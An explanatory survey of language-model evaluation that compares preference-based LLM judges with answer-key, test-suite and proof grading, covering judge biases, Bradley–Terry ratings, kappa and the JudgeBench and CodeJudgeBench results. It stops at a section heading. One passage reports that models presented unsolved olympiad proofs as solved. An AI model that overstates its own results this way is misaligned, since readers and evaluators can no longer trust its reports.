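# Evaluating language models on open-ended tasks and on tasks with a known correct answer: what carries over and what fails

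## Two ways to score a language model

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, such as answers, essays, proofs or computer code. To find out how good a model is, developers and outside testers give it a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and score its responses. The model being tested is called the candidate model. Scoring is the hard part because people use language models for two kinds of task, and a method that suits one may not suit the other.

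An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no single correct one. Suppose someone wants help with a letter to a brother after six years of silence. One good reply is a short apology they could copy out, and another is the advice to wait. Readers will like some replies better than others, and a few replies will be plainly bad. In a ground-truth task, a standard fixed in advance settles whether an answer is right. For example, a school mathematics competition might ask how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11. The answer is 130, and a reply that ends in 131 is wrong however well it reads. The standard here is an answer key, but for other tasks it is a suite of software tests or a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

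A score can therefore measure either which answer people prefer or whether an answer is correct. For the letter, an evaluator can measure only preference. For the counting problem, an evaluator could measure either, and the results may differ, because a reader who doesn't do the sum may well prefer a fluent, neatly laid out answer of 131 to the correct answer, a bare 130.

### Why people began to score by preference

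Evaluation naturally started with tasks that have an answer key, because a short program can mark the answers. A standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of academic subjects. By 2023, companies were training chat assistants on human feedback. Users strongly preferred these assistants to the base models they were built from, yet their scores on exams like MMLU hardly differed.

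*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an exam question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, both correctly answered that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life, LLaMA repeated in three ways that the money supply increases, while Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The two models earn the same mark on the exam question, but almost any user would prefer Vicuna.

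The follow-up has no answer key, and one would be hard to write. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which helps little when two good answers can have almost no words in common. That leaves human raters, whom Zheng and colleagues describe as the gold standard and also as "exceptionally slow and costly". The team recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on their benchmark, MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Their other project, Chatbot Arena, is a website where members of the public put a question of their choice to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

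An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute for human raters. Evaluators prompt a language model to score a candidate model's answer, or to make a pairwise comparison, which means deciding which of two answers to the same question is better. As a judge, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human raters in 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the humans agreed with one another in 81%.

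The tool was bound to spread to tasks with right answers, both because it was so cheap and because an answer key checks only the final answer. As Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof or Bluff?*, a model can reach the correct number through seriously faulty reasoning and lose no marks. Marking the reasoning takes experts. In their study of olympiad proofs, four people had to mark 264 solutions, each of them twice. A mathematician involved in a later test of research-level proofs told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", and that project had to pay its graders.

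A computer can check code by running it, but only if someone has already written suitable tests. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular open-source projects. They kept those that fixed a reported issue, came with tests, installed cleanly, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294, or roughly one in forty.

Professional tasks also often lack answer keys. When OpenAI compared rival models on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical tasks, it used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, according to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model. Evaluators can also move from judging preference to judging correctness without deciding to. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a 2026 paper on small judge models, lists correctness among the usual criteria for an LLM judge,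 along with relevance, coherence and instruction following, so one prompt covers both preference and correctness.

### What a grader can get wrong

On a task with a known correct answer, an answer is either right or wrong, and a grader, human or machine, either accepts or rejects it. This gives four possible outcomes, and the counting problem has examples of all four.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
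|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct verdict: the reply is 130 and gets the mark | False negative: the reply is "one hundred and thirty", and a program that looks for digits gives it nothing |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive: the reply is 131, and a judge that finds the working persuasive gives it the mark | Correct verdict: the reply is 131 and gets no mark |

Whether false positives or false negatives distort a score more depends on how often the model is right. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a model that is right 2% of the time will score about 7%, more than three times its true accuracy, mainly because of false positives. A model that is right 97% of the time will score about 92%, mainly because of false negatives.

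An evaluator can help the judge by showing it a reference answer, which is an answer taken as correct. Judging without one is called reference-free judging. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge both ways on ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders to make 20 trials. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading. It fell to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put its solution in the grading prompt as the reference. Ten questions is a tiny sample and GPT-4 is an old model, but these improvements required no outside knowledge. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own and went wrong only when it was shown the candidates' answers.

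The four cells have no exact counterpart for the letter to the brother. A judge that disagrees with most readers about which draft is better has failed to predict their taste, but there is no correct draft for it to have missed. Many open-ended answers do contain factual claims, however, and a judge choosing the better answer can miss errors in them. For example, Vicuna's reply about the Federal Reserve had interest rates rising when the Fed buys bonds, although such purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4, as the judge, called the reply "relevant and accurate".

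### Low scores, then high ones

For a while, the same generation of models did well on one kind of score and very poorly on the other. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 itself as the judge, and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94. Each SWE-bench task gives the model a bug report or feature request and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. The model has to produce a patch, and the task counts as resolved if the patch applies and the associated tests all pass. A GPT-4 model resolved 1.31% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. Claude 2 had the highest score in the original study, at 1.96%.

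The set-up caused some of that failure. A keyword search chose which files the model would see, and with a limit of 27,000 tokens (word fragments), the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it scored only 4.8%.

Mathematics showed a similar gap between two kinds of ground truth, final answers and full proofs. By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, an American competition where every answer is an integer. Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Seven models scored below 5%, and the best scored 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Almost all of the models' write-ups presented the problem as solved, so readers had little warning of these low scores.

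These results are now out of date. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by human engineers, as of June 2026, according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026). SWE-bench Pro is a harder test of the same type, with longer tasks. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it also judges about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

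Scores on proof-based contests have also risen. Enterprise DNA, citing the evaluation platform MathArena, reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. A jury of three language models graded the proofs, which people had done the year before. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the contest between national teams, Google DeepMind's systems improved from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In July 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored the full 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. An AFP report in The Standard adds that four other models also scored 42 when an investor, Deedy Das, gave them the same problems.

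FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems much harder than those in school competitions. A problem in its hardest tier, Tier 4, can take a specialist days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so marking is automatic. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6%.

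That last figure comes from a corrected version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and dropped 7 more, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The rise from 13% therefore reflects both better models and a better test. Scores on the revised version still vary widely, from 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97.6% for Astra. Astra's score is consistent with 40 right answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, so a single error in the answer key could account for the one miss.

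Newer results show the same pattern. Vals AI, an evaluation company, runs models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and scores their solutions with the official tests. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%.

| Date | Test | Score | Who or what marked it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2: 1.96% | Software tests | Jimenez and colleagues |
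| 2024 | IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 | Olympiad points scale | Luong and Lockhart |
| 2025 | USA olympiad | 7 of 11 models below 5%; best 30% | Human experts | Petrov and colleagues |
| July 2025 | IMO | Gemini Deep Think: 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators | Luong and Lockhart |
| 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, old version | GPT-5 Pro: 13% | Answer key | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | USA olympiad | GPT-5.4: 95.24% | Three language models | Enterprise DNA |
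| June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos 5: 80.3% | Software tests | R&D World |
| July 2026 | IMO | Huawei and Xiaohongshu models: 42 of 42 | IMO organisers (Xiaohongshu) | The Standard |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% | Answer key | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | Informatics olympiad | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra: 100% | Official software tests | Vals AI |

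Low scores now occur mainly on tests built because the old ones were no longer hard enough. OpenAI's launch table for Astra omits SWE-bench Pro but includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, where Astra scored 57.9%. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, goes further by using 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a proof checker to mark the answers. On a budget of $300 per problem, Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four systems settled none.

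Early evidence on whether one kind of score can stand in for the other was discouraging. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The model had learned a style that GPT-4 rated highly but had gained very little knowledge. A year later, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compared rankings of eight leading models and found that LLM judges ordered them much as people did, but that this order was only weakly related to results on benchmarks with fixed answers. The models of 2023 and 2024 had a lot of room to give appealing but wrong answers. Today's leading models are right far more often on tasks with checkable answers. It remains an open question whether a judge's preference between two of their answers now indicates which one is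 correct, and whether a near-perfect score on problems with known answers predicts which model's advice about the letter people would prefer.

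## How automatic evaluation imitates human preference

Automatic methods for estimating which answer people would prefer mostly follow the same steps. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts, collects two answers to each, and asks an LLM judge to compare them in both orders. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the evaluator records a tie. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a strength score for each candidate model. Finally, the evaluator checks the results against people's votes.

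### From prompts to verdicts

The choice of prompts strongly affects how far apart two models look. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations.

Benchmark designers therefore look for prompts that distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Software sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The team removed prompts with fewer than six of the qualities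 and topics with a low average, then drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics. Mathematical proofs and game development scored well, while a topic labelled "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored badly. The 500 chosen prompts are mostly technical problems, so a benchmark meant to predict human preference consists largely of tasks where an answer can be wrong.

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues measured this position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer was first. They proposed asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Asking once with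 the answers in random order takes half as many calls. The bias then cancels out on average over hundreds of prompts, although it can still decide any single verdict.

Position bias is now tiny in some judges and still large in others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge, but it also repeated its own verdicts most reliably when asked the same questions again, so a developer who tested only for repeatability would have ranked it first.

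### From verdicts to a strength score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate model i a single number, its strength θi. The probability that people (or a judge) prefer model i's answer to model j's depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi))

If the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 50%. If model i leads by 1, the exponential is about 0.37 and model i should win 73% of the time. A lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also predict the result for two models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win 88% of their comparisons. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

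To fit the model, a program starts with arbitrary strengths, compares the predicted win rates with the actual verdicts, and adjusts the strengths until those verdicts are as probable as possible. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so Chiang and colleagues fix one language model's strength at zero. They also give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that these pairs don't dominate the ranking.

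Chatbot Arena publishes these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%. The site used to calculate true Elo ratings, which give more weight to recent games. As *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains, the site now weights old and new votes equally, on the assumption that a model does not change.

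Each score has a margin of error. In the ranking method Chiang and colleagues describe, one model counts as behind another only if their error ranges do not overlap, so several models can share the same place.

### Four versions of the pipeline

Four well-known benchmarks use some or all of these steps. Chatbot Arena collects human votes, which the other three try to predict. Visitors can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million and also accuses the site of favouring some developers. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo instead of human voters and compares every model with the same baseline, according to *Length-Controlled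 AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge compares | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Answers from two models that the site picks | The visitor | Bradley–Terry strength on the Elo scale |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions by the researchers | Nothing: it grades one answer at a time | GPT-4 | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
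| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions typical of users of a chatbot demo | Candidate and baseline, in random order | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against the baseline |
| Arena-Hard | 500 filtered prompts from Chatbot Arena | Candidate and baseline, in both orders | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against the baseline, by way of Bradley–Terry |

MT-Bench fits the pipeline least well. Each of its questions has two parts. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The published score is an average of grades, and Zheng and colleagues used pairwise comparisons mainly to check how often the judge agreed with people. When they converted GPT-4's grades into pairwise verdicts, the verdicts matched its direct comparisons in 97% of the cases where neither method gave a tie.

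Comparing 20 models with one another takes 190 match-ups, while comparing each with a fixed baseline takes only 20. An Arena-Hard run requires 1,000 judgments and cost about $20 per model in 2024. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, so a clear loss can count for more than a narrow one.

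### Correcting for length and style

Early model judges often favored longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Dubois and colleagues found a larger effect on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo supplied the baseline answers and was also one of the candidates. When it has the same instructions as the baseline, it scores 50% by definition. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while adding one that told it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, a difference of more than 40 points between the two prompts.

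Their correction adds a term to the formula. If z is the difference in length between model i's answer and model j's, and γ is the weight that length carries with the judge, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi − γz))

The program estimates both γ and the strengths from the verdicts. The evaluator then gets a corrected win rate by setting z to zero, to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the two answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval's version also includes a term for how hard each instruction is for the baseline model. After the correction, the detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and 41.9%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

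People also like long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes by adding terms for length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists). The post measures length differences proportionally, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the formatting terms exceeded 0.031. For two equally strong models, one unit of the scaled length difference would raise the longer answer's win rate from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of the strongest formatting term would raise the win rate to less than 51%.

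These small effects reordered the leaderboard. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the controls.

LMSYS acknowledges that the correction could subtract quality along with style. Long answers may win because they are better, for example by showing the reasoning behind a result. A proper test would vary length at random and hold the content fixed.

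There is some evidence that the correction helps a judge imitate people. In AlpacaEval, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The Arena ranking in that test still included people's own taste for length, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than people do.

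Whether newer judges show a length bias depends on the test. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was padded or cut short, and found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A judge with no length bias might be a better judge, but it would imitate the human voters on Chatbot Arena slightly less well, because they tended to prefer longer answers.

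The evidence is less clear for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, however, and they considered their data too limited to draw a conclusion. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's slightly lower. Li and colleagues reduced this effect by combining GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 93.2% to 96.5%. In *Judging the Judges*, judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family when comparing Gemini with Claude.

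### How well judges reproduce human votes

In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, excluding ties. Ties included cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models in the study ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy.

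Results for whole rankings vary just as much. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human rankings, but only with style control on both sides. Without it, the correlation with Arena's general English ranking was 93.2%, or 0.80 on Kendall's tau, a stricter measure. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports much lower values for newer models. With baselines such as GPT-4.1 and o3 Mini, the tau between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's was between 0.43 and 0.54. Most of this disagreement was between the judge and the voters rather than a result of using a single baseline, because the same rankings had a tau above 0.9 with rankings made by comparing every pair of models.

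Percentage agreement can also make a judge look better than it is, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each compare 100 pairs of answers from a strong model A and a weak model B.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person prefers A** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Person prefers B** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

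Suppose a human and an automatic judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, A and B. Each prefers A in 80 pairs, and they agree on 80 pairs. If both had picked A 80% of the time at random, they would have agreed on about 68 pairs, 64 on A and 4 on B. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is 12 out of 32, so kappa is 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that picked A every time without reading anything would also agree with the human on 80 pairs, but its kappa would be 0.

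Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement and kappa for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 points for every judge, including the newest. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend that developers report kappa as the main figure.

Chance cannot account for a gap that large. With three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), luck alone would produce agreement about a third of the time, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the raw figures leave out ties and the kappa figures include them. With ties counted, GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, which is typical of the 2026 results, and the 63% agreement among people corresponds to about 0.45. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is therefore roughly what one person would score against another.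 It reflects how often people disagree about such answers and is weak evidence that the judges are poor.

Kappa can also understate how well a judge agrees with humans. RewardBench contains about 3,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and its standard loading program always puts that answer first. The human label is then always A, so the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement, and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the same judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design.

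The ranking of judges also changes with the benchmark, which is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a judge. Norman and colleagues' summary gives the largest move as 14 places, but in their detailed results Llama 3.3 70B moved 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Part of this is noise, because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. Neighbours in its ranking differ by an average of 0.6 points of kappa, so a trivial difference can move a judge several places. JudgeBench spreads the same judges over a range more than four times as wide. The study also switched off or restricted reasoning in the judges that can reason before answering, so its scores may understate what they can do in normal use.

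### How many votes a comparison needs

The human votes that serve as the standard are themselves limited by sample size. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) starts from a textbook formula for the number of votes needed to detect a real difference 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number is about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, so halving δ quadruples the votes needed. If people prefer a model 56% of the time, a lead of about 42 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, δ is 0.06 and detecting that preference takes about 731 votes, not counting ties.

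Lee then checked real data. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within ten points of an even split, and a typical pair among those six took about 500 votes to tell apart. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were that close and needed nearly 1,900. Close results were more common for computer code, at 41% of comparisons. They are a minority in Lee's tables, where the median Arena pair needed only 26 votes, although Lee writes in the summary that most comparisons are this difficult. But the close pairs are the ones that matter when a developer wants to know whether a new version is better than the last. Many human studies are too small to answer that question, and Lee warns against reading their inconclusive results as proof that two models are equally good.

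Small question sets cause the same problem for automatic benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared 20 models and counted a pair as separated if their error ranges did not overlap. MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, separated 23% of the pairs, and Arena-Hard separated 87%. Adding questions reduces only random error. If the judge's preferences consistently differ from people's, a larger benchmark will measure the judge's preferences more precisely.

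### What it means to validate a judge

When researchers call an LLM judge validated, they usually mean that it reproduces human votes, not that anyone checked whether the winning answers were correct. In the counting problem, a judge that preferred the wrong answer would be rated accurate if most voters preferred it too.

Chiang and colleagues checked a small sample of 160 Chatbot Arena battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5. They asked Berkeley graduate students to compare the answers again without seeing the models' names. The students had to fact-check each answer with a search engine or similar tools, which took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

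Those oversights affected the scores. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of its battles against Llama-2-13B according to the voters and 87% to 89% according to the two fact-checkers. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 79%, close to the voters' figure and well below the fact-checkers'. When GPT-4 Turbo faced GPT-3.5, its win rate under GPT-4's judging fell between the voters' and the fact-checkers' figures. On individual battles, GPT-4 agreed with the fact-checkers 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters did.

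## Judging correctness without an answer key

An LLM judge with no reference answer can check a reply by solving the problem itself and comparing results, or by finding a mistake in the reply. In the counting problem, 142 positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7, and 12 of those are also divisible by 11, which leaves 130. A judge could work this out, or notice that a reply ending in 131 subtracted 11 numbers instead of 12. A judge that does neither can only go by how plausible the reply looks, and wrong answers from a good model usually look plausible.

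Even the most capable judge will miss some errors if it sees only the assistant's reply. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looked up three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages did not establish the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it caught the mistake.

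They measured the effect on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have checked against source documents. Their score averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The worst of three judges scored 0.775 with the documents, while the best scored only 0.587 without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Most exam questions are easier for a judge because they contain everything a sufficiently able reader needs.

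### Telling the right answer from the wrong one

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. They took hard questions with known answers from existing benchmarks, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and marked the answers with a program. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each of these, they paired one right answer with one wrong answer to form a "discriminative pair". JudgeBench has 350 such pairs: 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

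Having one model write both answers removes some easy clues. If two models had written them, a judge could have favored the stronger model's style, or its own. The team also removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their formatting. One remaining pair concerns a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The right answer, 0.5 bits, comes from subtracting the noise power from the output power to find the signal power, then using that in the textbook formula. The wrong answer, 0.7925 bits, comes from using the output power in the formula instead.

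Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. It scored a point if it picked the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. With the Arena-Hard prompt and the same scoring method, GPT-4o scored 79.5% on MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference. Models trained specifically as judges mostly did worse, with JudgeLM-7B scoring 25.1% and PandaLM 13.1%.

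Tan and colleagues judge GPT-4o with the plain prompt too harshly when they put chance at 50% and conclude that it did no better than random guessing. A judge that tosses a coin for each order would be right both times in only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o must have recognised the right answer in a fair number of pairs, though not nearly enough to be trusted.

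The scoring rule also gives reward models an advantage. Developers train these models on human preferences to score each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result and guessing earns 50%. Five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and Tan and colleagues consider them comparable to much more powerful judges. On the coding pairs, four of the five scored exactly 50%.

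### Stronger judges and subtler errors

Those scores are out of date. Models that reason at length before answering already did much better when the paper came out, and by spring 2026 the best judges made few mistakes on these pairs.

| Judge | JudgeBench, both orders (Tan and colleagues) | JudgeBench, one verdict per pair (Norman and colleagues) | MT-Bench, agreement with human votes (Norman and colleagues) |
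|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | – | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% | 84.9% |

The two JudgeBench columns are not directly comparable because Norman and colleagues used a more lenient procedure, asking for one verdict per pair and leaving out ties. GPT-4o gained ten points from this change, so perhaps ten points of the newer judges' lead over the older scores also come from it, and the rest is real improvement.

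On MT-Bench, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than two points apart, so a developer who validated both against human votes would have no reason to pay for the better one.

A score of 96% still doesn't mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro can judge between today's leading models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the wrong answers in JudgeBench, and a judge that finds the questions easy will recognize them as wrong. Tan and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 270 new pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A model does badly on pairs it wrote because they come from questions it could not answer reliably.

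*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions evaluators usually face, where the judge must grade models about as strong as itself. They collected 1,055 programming contest problems and had models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write solutions, repair faulty ones and predict the output for given test inputs. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test. This gave 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and the judges had to pick the correct one without running any code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding problems, averaged 82.1% on CodeJudgeBench, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.1%. The score here is a plain average over both orders of each pair, so chance is 50%.

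The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Gemini was the stronger programmer, and its failures were harder to spot. Self-preference can't be the main reason for the drop, because the average across twelve judges fell by the same amount, from 79% to 62%.

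Training a model to judge didn't help much here either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained as a judge, averaged 62.6%, while QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, averaged 76.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect the training data, which mostly captures general human preferences and contains little code. A scale from 1 to 5 suits essays better than programs, which either work or don't. When judges graded each program on that scale instead of choosing between two, about half the cases were ties.

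### When the judge cannot answer the question

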